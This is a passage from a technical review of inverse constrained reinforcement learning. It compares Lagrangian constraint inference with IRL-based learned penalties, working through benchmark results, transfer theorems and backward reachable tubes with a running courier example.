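4. Measure how much the new constraint reduces the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the predicted trajectories and the demonstrations. If the reduction is above a chosen threshold, keep the constraint and return to step 1. Otherwise, discard it and stop.

Choosing constraints one by one may miss the best combination. After $i$ rounds, though, the chosen constraints rule out at least $1-(1-1/i)^i$, and so at least 63%, of the probability that the best set of $i$ constraints would rule out.

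On a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and a forbidden state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an expert heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. Scobee and Sastry also learned a reward from walks without an obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around one. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three free cells.

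The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If the courier has a budget of 0.25, a record of 20 trips will almost certainly include a fast one, and a single fast trip rules out a ban. The method would then infer no constraint on the fast route, even though an unconstrained courier would take it on 98% of trips.

### Learning a constraint with a neural network

Checking every state and action separately is impractical when there are very many of them, or when they are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ instead, whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The score of a trajectory $\tau$ is the product of the scores of its steps, so one clearly forbidden step brings the whole trajectory close to zero. Putting this score in place of the yes-or-no test above gives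 a likelihood with the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy under the current constraint. Each update raises the scores of steps that are common in the demonstrations and lowers the scores of steps that are common under $\pi$. If the two sets of trajectories look alike, the terms cancel and learning stops.

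After updating the network, the algorithm trains the policy again, with $1-\zeta$ as the cost and a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. The budget is zero in theory, but no policy could meet it because the network never outputs exactly 1, so every step has a small positive cost. Anwar and colleagues therefore use a very small positive budget. They also add a term that rewards outputs near 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

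They compared this method with one that has no multiplier and maximises $r + \log\zeta$. The second term is a penalty of $-\log\zeta$, which is zero for a permitted step and grows without limit as $\zeta$ approaches zero. This version borrows from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. On a small grid and two simulated robots, the penalty worked as well as the constraint, and both reached the expert's level.

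The two methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues reused the networks learned with one robot to train others with different bodies or rewards. Only the network from the constraint method led to expert-level performance. With the network from the penalty method, the new robots kept to the limit but earned even less reward than robots trained without any constraint, apparently because the network was too restrictive.

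The new robots were all trained in the same way, with the learned network as the cost in a constrained problem, so the test compared two ways of learning the network. Because it did not compare enforcing a limit with applying a penalty, the result doesn't show that constraints work better than penalties.

### A game with three players

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the multiplier is needed at all. They start from a formulation by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, which treats constraint inference as a game between a cost, a multiplier and a policy. With $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathcal{C}$ for the class of possible costs, the game is

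$$\max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{\big[J_r(\pi_E)-\lambda J_c(\pi_E)\big]-\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first bracket is the expert's reward after penalties, and the second is the learner's. The policy player maximizes the second bracket. The other two players choose the cost and its multiplier to maximize the first bracket minus the second.

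The budget does not appear. The Lagrangian of each policy contains the term $\lambda b$, and subtracting one Lagrangian from the other removes it. What remains is a limit set by the expert's own cost, as we can see by rearranging the expression in braces:

$$J_r(\pi_E) - \Big\{J_r(\pi) + \lambda\big(J_c(\pi_E) - J_c(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

The part in braces is the Lagrangian of a CMDP with budget $J_c(\pi_E)$. By strong duality, the game's value for a given cost is therefore the expert's reward minus the highest reward of any policy that meets this budget. The value is never positive, because the expert's policy meets the budget too, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for that budget.

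With a cost of 1 per fast trip, the courier earns 7 and spends 0.25, so at price $\lambda$ the best policy leaves a value of

$$7 - 0.25\lambda - \max\{6,\; 10-\lambda\}.$$

This is −1.5 at a multiplier of 2, zero at 4 and −0.25 at 5, so the multiplier player picks 4. The 0.25 is the cost the courier actually incurred. With a slack budget of 1.2, the courier would incur a cost of only 1, and the game would include that 1 but not the 1.2. An algorithm that trains the policy as a constrained problem still needs a budget, which researchers usually set by convention.

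### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

In this game, $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. Theorem 4.1 of Hugessen and colleagues uses this to remove one of the players. Suppose that the class of costs is closed under non-negative scaling, so that if it contains $c$, it also contains $\lambda c$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$. Then the game has the same value as

$$\max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{\big[J_r(\pi_E)-J_c(\pi_E)\big]-\big[J_r(\pi)-J_c(\pi)\big]\Big\}.$$

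To prove that the two games have equal values, note that the original game's value is at least the simpler game's, because its multiplier player can always choose $\lambda = 1$. The reverse inequality holds because, for any cost $c$ and multiplier $\lambda$, the simpler game's cost player can choose $\lambda c$ directly.

The simpler game is IRL with a known reward term. Solving it means finding a total reward $r - c$ under which no policy does better than the expert, where only $c$ is unknown. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also ask whether a standard reward-inference algorithm can incorporate a constraint this way.

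The second half of the theorem connects the game to the usual form of IRL, in which the policy is chosen before the reward. It assumes that every reward and cost is a weighted sum of fixed features and that any weights are allowed. Only a policy's expected total of each feature then matters. If the attainable totals form a convex, closed and bounded set, the order of choice does not affect the game's value, by Sion's minimax theorem.

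The published proof has a gap here. It gets convexity by treating the set of totals as a product of intervals, one for each feature, as if a policy could choose each total independently. The courier can't do this if the features are the shares of fast and slow trips. Each share can be anything from 0 to 1, but the two must add up to 1, so the attainable pairs form a line segment, not a square. The set of totals is still convex, because averages of occupancy measures are themselves occupancy measures.

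When the weights are arbitrary, the known reward $r$ belongs to the same class as the costs, so $r - c$ can be any function in that class and knowing $r$ does not narrow the search. An observer could run IRL without the reward and then subtract the answer from $r$ to get the cost. Learning a cost therefore also allows the uninformative solutions of IRL. For example, a cost of 10 for the fast route and 6 for the slow one cancels the reward, makes every policy equally good, and gives the game its maximum value of zero.

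Entropy regularisation rules out that answer, because a courier with no net reward for either route would split the trips evenly. Subtracting the known reward still identifies $\lambda^* c$ only up to a potential-shaping term. The inferred cost is also in units of reward. For the courier, it is 5.10 per fast trip, and the matching budget is about 1.27 instead of 0.25.

The theorem covers only the values of the games, so the problem with ties remains without entropy. Solving the simpler game gives the right cost of 4 for the fast route, but an agent trained on that game could take the fast route on any share of its trips.

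### Costs that cannot be rescaled

The proof fails if the class of cost functions does not allow scaling. Suppose costs must be 0 or 1 and there is no multiplier. The observer can then assign a fast trip a cost of at most 1, so the trip's net reward is at least 9, compared with 6 for the slow route. With entropy weight 1 and the maximum cost, the predicted share of fast trips is 95% instead of 25%. Without entropy, the simpler game has value −2.25, while the game with a multiplier still has value zero. Methods like that of Anwar and colleagues, whose costs can't exceed 1, therefore need a separate multiplier.

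A higher cap works only if it is at least as large as the penalty the expert's behaviour implies. That penalty can be large when harm is rare. When the fast route passed the school once in a thousand trips, it took a penalty of over 4,000 to reproduce a ban. A cap of 20 would lower the route's average net reward by at most 0.02 per trip.

Bounds are still useful in practice. They help keep training stable, and a cost that is never negative can only discourage the agent from doing things. Hugessen and colleagues tried two compromises. Their basic version clips the cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards as training proceeds, so that the necessary penalties stay within that range. Clipping violates the theorem's assumption, as they acknowledge, and can leave the network with no gradient to learn from. The other version has no upper bound and discourages negative costs without ruling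 them out. It also adds the average squared cost of the expert's steps to the training loss.

Removing all bounds also causes a problem when the constraint is hard. Under entropy regularisation, only an infinite penalty fully reproduces a ban, so the size of the learned cost depends on when training stops and on any other regularisation. That size is therefore a poor measure of how much the expert dislikes the fast route.

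### The benchmark

Hugessen and colleagues compared methods using the tasks and demonstrations from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Five of these tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robot control research. The reward in most of them depends on the distance covered. Each task limits the robot's position along one axis, and crossing the limit has a cost of 1. The benchmark's designers gave the experts the limit during training, and excluded any trajectory that crossed it from the standard demonstrations.

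The benchmark has two main measures. The violation rate is the share of runs with at least one violation. The feasible reward is the total reward an agent collects before its first violation.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of the GAIL-style penalty, which they call GACL, and a version of the Lagrangian method, which they call MECL. These are the average results over 100 test runs:

| Task | Position limit | GACL: feasible reward | GACL: violations | MECL: feasible reward | MECL: violations |
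|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | $x \ge -3$ | 3,480 | 0% | 3,020 | 40% |
| Ant | $x \ge -3$ | 7,210 | 0% | 8,550 | 0% |
| Pendulum | $x \ge -0.015$ | 0.85 | 100% | 1.02 | 73% |
| Walker | $x \ge -3$ | 28 | 0% | 127 | 19% |
| Swimmer | $x \le 0.5$ | 578 | 42% | 64 | 88% |

The penalty method had fewer violations on three tasks and more on one, and it earned more reward on two. On two highway-driving tasks, its violation rates were 14% and 19%, compared with 31% and 41% for MECL, but it earned far less reward. Liu and colleagues took the driving results as a sign that adding penalties to the reward can lead to much worse policies. If the theorem is right, however, the policies could have been worse because of how this particular penalty was learned.

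### Inverse reinforcement learning against the Lagrangian baseline

Hugessen and colleagues trained their IRL variants on the five MuJoCo tasks for five million steps each, with five random seeds. They compared the variants with GACL and MECL, using the benchmark's own code and settings for both. To combine results across tasks, they divided feasible reward by the expert's reward and computed the mean, median, interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results), and average shortfall from the target.

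The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics. Its feasible reward was also generally higher, though not always significantly. The full version, IRL-Plus, replaces clipping with the squared-cost term, estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost network. IRL-Plus significantly outperformed MECL on all four statistics for feasible reward and on three of the four for violation rate.

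Most of the gain over the basic version came from the squared-cost term. The separate networks and the resets helped a little when combined, but neither helped on its own.

The results behind these averages vary a lot. In three of the five tasks, at least one IRL variant had a clearly higher feasible reward than MECL, with a comparable violation rate. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. Hugessen and colleagues describe the variance as substantial and call reducing it a priority.

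They also point out that the methods differ in their training algorithm as well as the multiplier. The IRL variants use soft actor-critic (SAC), while MECL and GACL use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which may explain some of the difference in results. They tried to settle this by building a Lagrangian version with SAC, but none of the six combinations of learning rates they tested worked consistently across tasks. They therefore conclude that some versions of IRL can compete with Lagrangian methods, not that IRL is always better.

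These results shift the burden of proof to those who claim that the multiplier makes constraint inference much more effective, because we would expect to see some sign of such an advantage on these tasks. But a cleaner test would train both kinds of method with the same algorithm and tune them with equal effort.

### Unsafe demonstrations

Earlier results had suggested that the Lagrangian method handles flawed demonstrations better. Liu and colleagues added random actions while generating data, so that some trajectories exceeded the limit. GACL performed poorly as the share of unsafe trajectories rose. MECL was the most robust, but it also got much worse when 80% were unsafe.

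Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test on Half-Cheetah with 20%, 50% and 80% unsafe trajectories. GACL earned no feasible reward. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL on average in all three cases, but its results varied so much that the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods had violation rates near zero. At least on this task, then, GACL's weakness does not extend to every method that learns a penalty.

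These runs are not a good test of soft constraints, because their violations come from random actions, whatever those actions earn, whereas an expert with a positive budget exceeds the limit when doing so earns the most reward. The measures are also unsuitable because they treat every violation as a failure. A learner that copied the courier perfectly, with 25% fast trips, would have a violation rate of 68% in runs of four trips.

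### Why the results say little about positive budgets

The tasks mostly forbid certain positions outright, and the standard demonstrations contain no violations. A method can do well by learning which positions the expert never visits and penalizing them heavily. It doesn't need to learn the exact penalty, because any sufficiently large one will keep the agent away. With a positive budget, the size of the penalty matters. For example, the courier makes 50% of its trips fast at a penalty of 4 and 25% at 5.10.

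The squared-cost term in IRL-Plus also builds in the assumption of a hard constraint. Its purpose is to press the cost of everything the expert does towards zero, which makes sense if the expert never breaks the rule. For an expert with a positive budget, it makes the penalty too small. Take the courier with entropy weight 1, fix the cost of the slow route at zero, and give the term a weight of 0.1, the coefficient in the paper. The fitted penalty for the fast route is then the value of $x$ that solves

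$$\frac{1}{1+e^{x-4}} = 0.25 + 0.05x.$$

The left side is the learner's share of fast trips at penalty $x$, and the right side is the expert's share plus the contribution of the squared-cost term. The solution is about 4.17, so the learner would take the fast route on 46% of trips instead of 25%. More demonstrations would not correct this error if the term's weight stayed the same. Removing the term would correct it, but adding the term improved benchmark performance more than any other change.

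Theorem 4.1 doesn't require a budget of zero. In principle, IRL with a known reward can infer the right penalty for an expert with any positive budget if the entropy weight is known, but the experiments don't test this. Since the learned function is a cost only up to scale, anyone who uses it as a constraint in a new task has to supply a budget in matching units.

### A later comparison

SafeQIL, proposed by Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrations, instead of inferring a cost function. The agent receives mostly the task's reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and mostly a penalty of $\log\phi(s)$ elsewhere, which gets harsher the less familiar the state is. The method also discourages the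 agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above the estimated value of the closest matching demonstrated step. This is meant to prevent high rewards from leading the agent into states the expert avoided, while still letting it learn how to get back.

SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of environments for safe reinforcement learning, with 40 human demonstrations per task and three random seeds. Its average cost was 30% to 92% lower than that of an unconstrained SAC agent, and on every task it was also lower than that of Anwar and colleagues' method.

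The comparison with VICRL, a method from the benchmark that infers a probability distribution over constraints, was more even. VICRL had the lower average cost on three of the four tasks, though on one of these the difference was negligible (55.8 against 57.2). On two of them it earned much less reward than SafeQIL, for example −14.1 against −3.8 in a task where a simulated car must press buttons. With three seeds, even large differences are uncertain. SafeQIL's average cost on the button task was 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

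None of this changes the comparison between IRL and Lagrangian methods very much. Papadopoulos and Vouros did not include the IRL variants of Hugessen and colleagues. Their closest baseline combines SAC with GAIL, but its reward comes from the classifier, so it tests imitation rather than a penalty added to a known reward. The training algorithms also differ again, since SafeQIL builds on SAC and the two constraint-inference methods it is compared with build on PPO. On a navigation task, for instance, one version of Anwar and colleagues' method had an average cost of 63, compared with 49 for unconstrained SAC. Unconstrained PPO with the same settings had a cost of 61, so much of the gap appears even without a constraint.

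The human demonstrators had a cost of zero on all four tasks, so these data too come from people who behaved as if under a ban. SafeQIL relies on this, because it treats whatever appears in the demonstrations as safe. Given the courier's record, in which a quarter of trips take the fast route, it would classify that route as familiar, and little would limit the agent to using it no more often than that.

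## When does an inferred constraint predict behaviour that a learned penalty gets wrong?

With entropy weight 1, a budget of 0.25 and a penalty of 5.10 per fast trip both lead the courier to take the fast route on 25% of trips, but they predict different behaviour once the courier's circumstances change. Under the budget, the implied penalty per fast trip adjusts to keep the average cost at 0.25, whereas a fixed penalty lets the average cost change.

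### The courier in new circumstances

Suppose the fast route's reward exceeds the slow route's by $\Delta$ and each fast trip has cost $k$. The share of fast trips is then

$$p_{\text{budget}} = \min\Big\{\frac{b}{k},\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}\Big\}, \qquad p_{\text{penalty}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda k-\Delta}},$$

where $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is the share the courier would choose with no limit at all. The original record has $\Delta = 4$ and $k = 1$.

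| What changes | Courier with a budget of 0.25 | Courier with a penalty of 5.10 per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Fast reward rises from 10 to 12 | 25% | 71% |
| Fast reward falls to 8 | 25% | 4% |
| Fast reward falls to 4 | 12% | 0.1% |
| Cost of a fast trip halves | 50% | 81% |
| Budget doubles to 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

When the fast reward rises to 12, the multiplier rises from 5.10 to 7.10, which exactly cancels the extra reward. The learned penalty stays at 5.10, so the penalised courier takes the fast route far more often. When the cost of a fast trip halves, the budget allows twice as many fast trips. The penalty per fast trip falls to 2.55, and the penalised courier takes the fast route 81% of the time, so its average cost is 0.41, above the budget of 0.25. If the budget changes, only the constrained courier responds.

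The inferred constraint also predicts when the limit stops affecting behaviour. If the fast reward falls below about 4.90, the courier would choose fewer than 25% fast trips even without the limit, so the budget becomes slack, but a penalty would still discourage fast trips.

The row for the halved cost assumes that both models account for the change. The demonstrations reveal only a penalty of 5.10 on the fast route. If the observer attaches that penalty to the route itself rather than to the harm done along it, the penalised courier still takes 25% fast trips after the harm has halved. A constraint learned as "at most 25% fast trips" has the same defect. Either model can account for the change only if its learned function depends on a measure of the harm.

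Which column is right depends on the courier. If the courier pays a toll of 5.10, the penalty predicts correctly and the inferred constraint is wrong by just as much. More trips at the original reward could not show which column is right, but trips after a change in the reward can. After the rise to 12, twenty trips would nearly always be enough to tell a share of 25% from one of 71%.

The same reasoning applies if the observer has records from both rewards. A courier with a budget makes 25% of trips fast under each reward, so no single penalty fits both records. With equal amounts of data from each, the best single penalty is about 6.35, which predicts 9% fast trips at the lower reward and 41% at the higher one. One cost and one budget fit both records, with a multiplier of 5.10 at the lower reward and 7.10 at the higher one. Because the multipliers differ, the theorem of Hugessen and colleagues,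 which absorbs the multiplier into the cost, works for only one task at a time. Kim and colleagues make the related point that running IRL on the pooled data would not be enough, because their method scales the learned constraint separately for each task.

### Transferring a ban

Yue and colleagues study transfer mainly for hard constraints. They compare a learned cost, which the agent enforces as a constraint in the new environment, with a reward correction, which the agent adds to the new reward. A reward correction is a learned penalty with its sign reversed.

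Their worked example is a grid with two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal at the top left is worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.7. The middle cell of the left column is forbidden, so the expert detours through the right column. At the cell just below the forbidden one, going straight up is worth $0.7 \times 7 = 4.9$, and the detour is worth $0.7 \times 3.43 \approx 2.4$. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell reduces the value of going up to 1.9, which is less than the value of the detour and so explains the expert's choice.

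In the new environment the goal is worth 20, and the agent sometimes slips at four cells, three of them on the detour. Going up is now worth $-3 + 0.7 \times 14 = 6.8$ and the detour about 4.0, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward would have caused this even without slipping, because the detour would then be worth 4.8. A positive cost on the cell with a budget of zero still forbids entering it.

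Lemma 5.2 generalises the advantage of the constraint to actions that would earn more than the expert's policy in both the old and the new environment. An optimal expert who passes up such an action in the old environment must have been obeying a constraint, so any cost function that explains the expert's behaviour must assign the action a cost. With a budget of zero, the agent then avoids the action in the new environment too.

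The lemma does not cover unsafe actions that did not tempt the expert. Suppose a back road also passes the school but has a reward of only 3. A courier under a ban would avoid it just because of its low reward, so the observer has no reason to give it a cost. If its reward later rises to 15, the learned constraint may allow it. The proof also assumes that the cost falls on the tempting action itself. But the demonstrations show only that the action leads to a cost at some point, and under new dynamics the action may lead somewhere else.

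Theorem 5.3 gives conditions under which a reward correction fails in a new environment. In the old environment, the correction makes the unsafe action worse than the expert's. It fails if, for every alternative to the unsafe action, the move to the new environment raises the unsafe action's value relative to that alternative by more than the alternative's old lead. In the grid, the detour led going up by 0.5. The move raised the value of going up by 4.9 and that of the detour by 1.6, so going up gained 3.3 on the detour, more than the detour's lead.

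The theorem shows only that some corrections fail. Any correction below about −2.5 explains the expert's detour, and a correction of −10 would also have kept the agent out of the forbidden cell in the new environment. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the agent always has a safe option, a penalty above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ on each forbidden action outweighs anything the agent could earn afterwards. For rewards up to 20 and a discount factor of 0.7, that threshold is about 67. Without entropy, a large enough penalty therefore transfers a ban across rewards and dynamics as reliably as a constraint does. But the demonstrations do not determine how large the penalty must be, and enforcing a constraint does not require knowing this.

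### Data and guarantees

The extra safety has a price in data, at least according to the known bounds. Yue and colleagues assume that the observer can query any state and action, and receives a next state and an expert's action in return. The observer stops when the set of answers that fit the estimated environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the set that fits the true one. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most

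$$\frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for a reward correction and }\; \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for a cost.}$$

The bound for a correction is smaller by a factor of about $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is roughly one eleventh for a discount factor of 0.7 and one ten-thousandth for 0.99.

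The difference arises because an observer who learns a cost must first work out which actions would have earned more than the expert's. The quantity $\sigma$ grows as the smallest such gain shrinks, so forbidden actions that would have earned only slightly more are the hardest to identify. The comparison does not prove that learning a cost always takes more data, because it is between two upper bounds, and $\varepsilon$ measures errors in reward in one and errors in cost in the other.

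Safety alone is easy to transfer, because an agent could simply forbid everything the expert did not do. Theorem 5.7 asks whether a learned cost also lets the agent earn nearly as much as it could. It assumes that the true cost is the same in both environments, that the objective includes an entropy bonus, and that every policy spends at least some minimum share of time in each permitted state. The proof bounds the loss in the new environment by

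$$\frac{1}{2\eta}\Big(d\,\sin\theta + \sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\rho}\,\Big)^2.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the true and learned penalised rewards, ignoring shaping terms, and $\theta$ is the largest angle between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. The term $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss that the learned cost would cause with the new reward under the old dynamics, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ are constants. A cost that does well with the new reward under the old dynamics therefore also does well with it under slightly different dynamics.

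The bound is numerically very weak. For a grid of 49 states with eight actions, a discount factor of 0.7, entropy weight 1 and penalised rewards up to 1, the formula for $\rho$ gives less than $10^{-11}$. The bound is useful only if the error $\varepsilon_1$ is even smaller. An observer also cannot calculate $d$ or $\varepsilon_1$ without knowing the true cost.

### What the transfer experiments test

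Yue and colleagues ran both methods on four grids of that size. In the original grids, the goal was worth 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the new versions, the agent moved at random 10% of the time and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, respectively. The reward correction matched the expert sooner than the learned constraint did in the original grids. In the new grids, agents using the correction entered forbidden cells, while the costs of agents using the learned constraint fell towards zero and their rewards approached the expert's.

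The learned corrections were smaller than about half a unit of reward. They kept the agent away from the forbidden cells when the goal was worth 1, but predictably failed to do so when it was worth 7 or 15. The experiment did not include a larger correction that would have fitted the demonstrations equally well.

They also tested the benchmark's simulated half-cheetah robot, which must not run too far backwards. In the new environment, they multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the robot's observations. The robot again learned faster at first with the correction, but the correction then failed to prevent violations. The learned cost transferred better. The test used three random seeds and the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, which clips its learned cost. The stronger IRL-Plus might have done better.

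A further test used a positive budget of 0.015 on the first grid and changed only the reward:

| Reward at the goal | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned correction | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Learned cost | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The courier showed the same pattern when the fast reward rose. A new reward changes neither a policy's cost nor the budget, so it can't make an unsafe policy satisfy the constraint.

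A learned cost that explains an expert's behaviour can fail when the dynamics change. In an example from Yue and colleagues, the true cost of entering a cell is 1 and the budget is 0.8, leaving out a discount that affects both equally. The expert avoids the cell, and a learned cost of 0.85 explains this because it exceeds the budget. In the new environment, the agent's attempt to enter succeeds only 90% of the time. The expected cost of an attempt is then 0.765 under the learned cost, which is within the budget, but 0.9 under the true cost, which exceeds it.

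The learned cost goes wrong here because the expert's behaviour shows only that the true cost exceeds 0.8. An expert free to randomise would enter the cell on 80% of runs, and an observer could then work out that the cost is 1. For positive budgets, however, the theory behind Yue and colleagues' set of possible costs assumes that the expert never randomises. It therefore does not cover the courier, whose mixture of routes reveals the ratio of the budget to the cost.

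### Reusing a learned penalty as a cost

Hugessen and colleagues want to extract safety constraints from the data and later use them to constrain the learning of other tasks, rather than carry a fixed penalty into those tasks. This suggests a reply to Yue and colleagues, which is that an observer can learn the cost with IRL, put it into a new CMDP, and let a new multiplier adjust.

The reply works for the courier. IRL with a known reward returns a cost of 5.10 per fast trip, and in those units the courier's average cost is 1.27. If the budget stays at 1.27 and the fast reward rises to 12, the new multiplier is 1.39. The total penalty on a fast trip is then $1.39 \times 5.10 \approx 7.10$, and the predicted share of fast trips is again 25%.

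It also works in the grid, where treating the correction of −3 as a cost of 3 with a budget of zero keeps the agent out of the forbidden cell however large the goal's reward is. If an action would have gained more than the expert's policy, a correction that makes the expert optimal must lower that action's value by at least the difference. The correction therefore penalises the actions that Lemma 5.2 covers. The advantage that Yue and colleagues found comes largely from enforcing the learned function as a constraint, but they did not test this with a function learned by an IRL algorithm.

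Using the function as a constraint can even correct errors in its scale. The squared-cost term in IRL-Plus would lower the courier's learned penalty from 5.10 to about 4.17, and with that penalty the predicted share of fast trips is 46%. If 4.17 is instead the cost per fast trip, the budget is $0.25 \times 4.17 \approx 1.04$, and the predicted share is 25% again. The prediction depends only on the ratio of the budget to the cost per fast trip, as long as the observer measures both in the same units.

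To reuse a cost in this way, the observer has to keep it separate from the reward. If an algorithm returns only total rewards of 4.90 and 6 for the two routes, the observer has no separate cost to multiply by 1.39, and can recover it by subtraction only if they know the old rewards. A similar problem arises in ordinary IRL when each demonstration reflects both a goal and a set of dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (2026) notes that a reward learned from both together may fail for a new combination of goal and dynamics. It learns separate representations so that it can take the goal from one demonstration and the dynamics from another.

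The new task also needs a budget. For a ban, the budget is zero in any units, provided that the learned cost is never negative and is exactly zero for safe behaviour. For a positive budget, the demonstrations provide a figure for the old task, but someone has to decide whether it applies to the new one. For example, we can't tell from the courier's old trips whether the limit is per trip or per week. If the budget of 0.25 per trip stands for one fast trip in a four-trip week, it falls to 0.125 per trip when the courier starts making eight trips a week.

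### A single task can forbid too much

An inferred cost function transfers to a new task only if it is right about behaviour that the expert had no occasion to show. Kim and colleagues explain that demonstrations of one task are often not enough, because an entropy-regularised learner sometimes visits every state it can reach, whereas the demonstrations cover only the states that were useful for the expert's task. The algorithm can therefore improve its score by forbidding all the other states. Forbidding them does little harm on the original task but may make a different one impossible.

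They therefore use demonstrations from $K$ tasks in the same environment. Each task has its own known reward $r^i$ and expert $\pi_E^i$, but all share one constraint. The algorithm plays the game

$$\max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge 0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big\{J_{r^i-\lambda^i c}(\pi_E^i) - J_{r^i-\lambda^i c}(\pi^i)\Big\}.$$

In each round, the algorithm solves $K$ constrained problems under the current cost, then updates the cost using their pooled data. If an expert visits a state in one task, forbidding that state separates the learners from the experts less well.

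Their Lemma 3.2 concerns when the tasks determine the cost completely. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal, give up reward because of the constraint, and behave in a way that no mixture of the others could reproduce. According to the lemma, the cost is then unique up to scaling, but this overlooks potential shaping, which changes every policy's cost by the same amount and so cannot be detected by comparing experts.

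Kim and colleagues consider this requirement too demanding for practice and also prove a statistical guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, a constraint learned from enough of them will work well on new tasks from the same distribution. Under a budget of zero, the learner then comes close to the experts in both reward and true cost. The guarantee applies to the average over tasks, so the learner could still do badly on an unusual one. It also assumes that the experts' average true cost is at most zero.

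Before testing several tasks, Kim and colleagues checked whether one task could be enough to infer a constraint when the observer knows its form. A simulated four-legged robot had to keep its speed below 0.75 or stay on one side of a line. The algorithm only had to learn a linear function of the robot's speed or position, and it recovered both limits. After they added noise to the expert's actions, it no longer recovered the exact limits, but the learned policy still got more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

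In the main experiment, the robot had to cross a maze to one of ten goals along the maze's right-hand edge. It could walk through walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. The map learned from a single goal's data showed 15 of the 64 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Learning ten separate constraints and averaging them still blocked six goals, and taking the highest cost from any of the ten constraints blocked all ten goals. The map learned from the pooled data matched the real maze in all 100 cells.

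Walls are a hard constraint, so the maze doesn't test whether several tasks can be used to infer a positive budget. The pooled data helped because demonstrations for other goals passed through cells that a single task left unvisited. The goals also covered the whole edge of the maze, which left few open cells that no expert had a reason to enter.

### Constraints that include the dynamics

Even with perfect coverage, constraint inference can't distinguish states that count as failure from states that make failure unavoidable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. For example, a driver who has to avoid a tree also avoids being close to it at high speed, because the car couldn't stop in time. The states that count as failure, such as hitting the tree, form the failure set. The backward reachable tube is the larger set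 of states from which the driver can't avoid failure.

In their Lemma 4.1, one expert must avoid the failure set and another must avoid the whole tube. Any policy that enters the tube ends in failure, so the first expert must stay out of the tube too. The second expert avoids failure because the failure set is part of the tube. Both experts therefore choose among the same policies and have the same optimal ones.

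Theorem 4.2 shows which set the algorithm returns. With an entropy bonus and no constraint, the learner visits every state with some probability. The expert visits every state outside the tube with some probability, but none inside it. The best classifier for telling them apart gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s) = \ln\frac{\text{learner's share of time in } s}{\text{expert's share of time in } s},$$

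which is infinite exactly on the tube. The proof needs an ideal classifier and an expert who covers the whole safe region. With several tasks, the experts only have to cover it between them.

The tube depends on the vehicle. Suppose the courier drives towards a closed gate at 10 metres per second. A van that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, and one with half the braking power needs 20. The failure set, hitting the gate, is the same for both, but the constraint learned from the first van forbids being within 10 metres of the gate at that speed, and the one learned from the second forbids being within 20.

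Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, using Kim and colleagues' algorithm and demonstrations for about 200 start-goal pairs. One car could steer and change speed about twice as strongly as the other. They computed each car's tube separately with a standard numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger one. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations rarely covered. They suggest that earlier work missed the effect because researchers often test on agile robots, which can turn away or stop almost at once, so the tube is hardly larger than the failure set.

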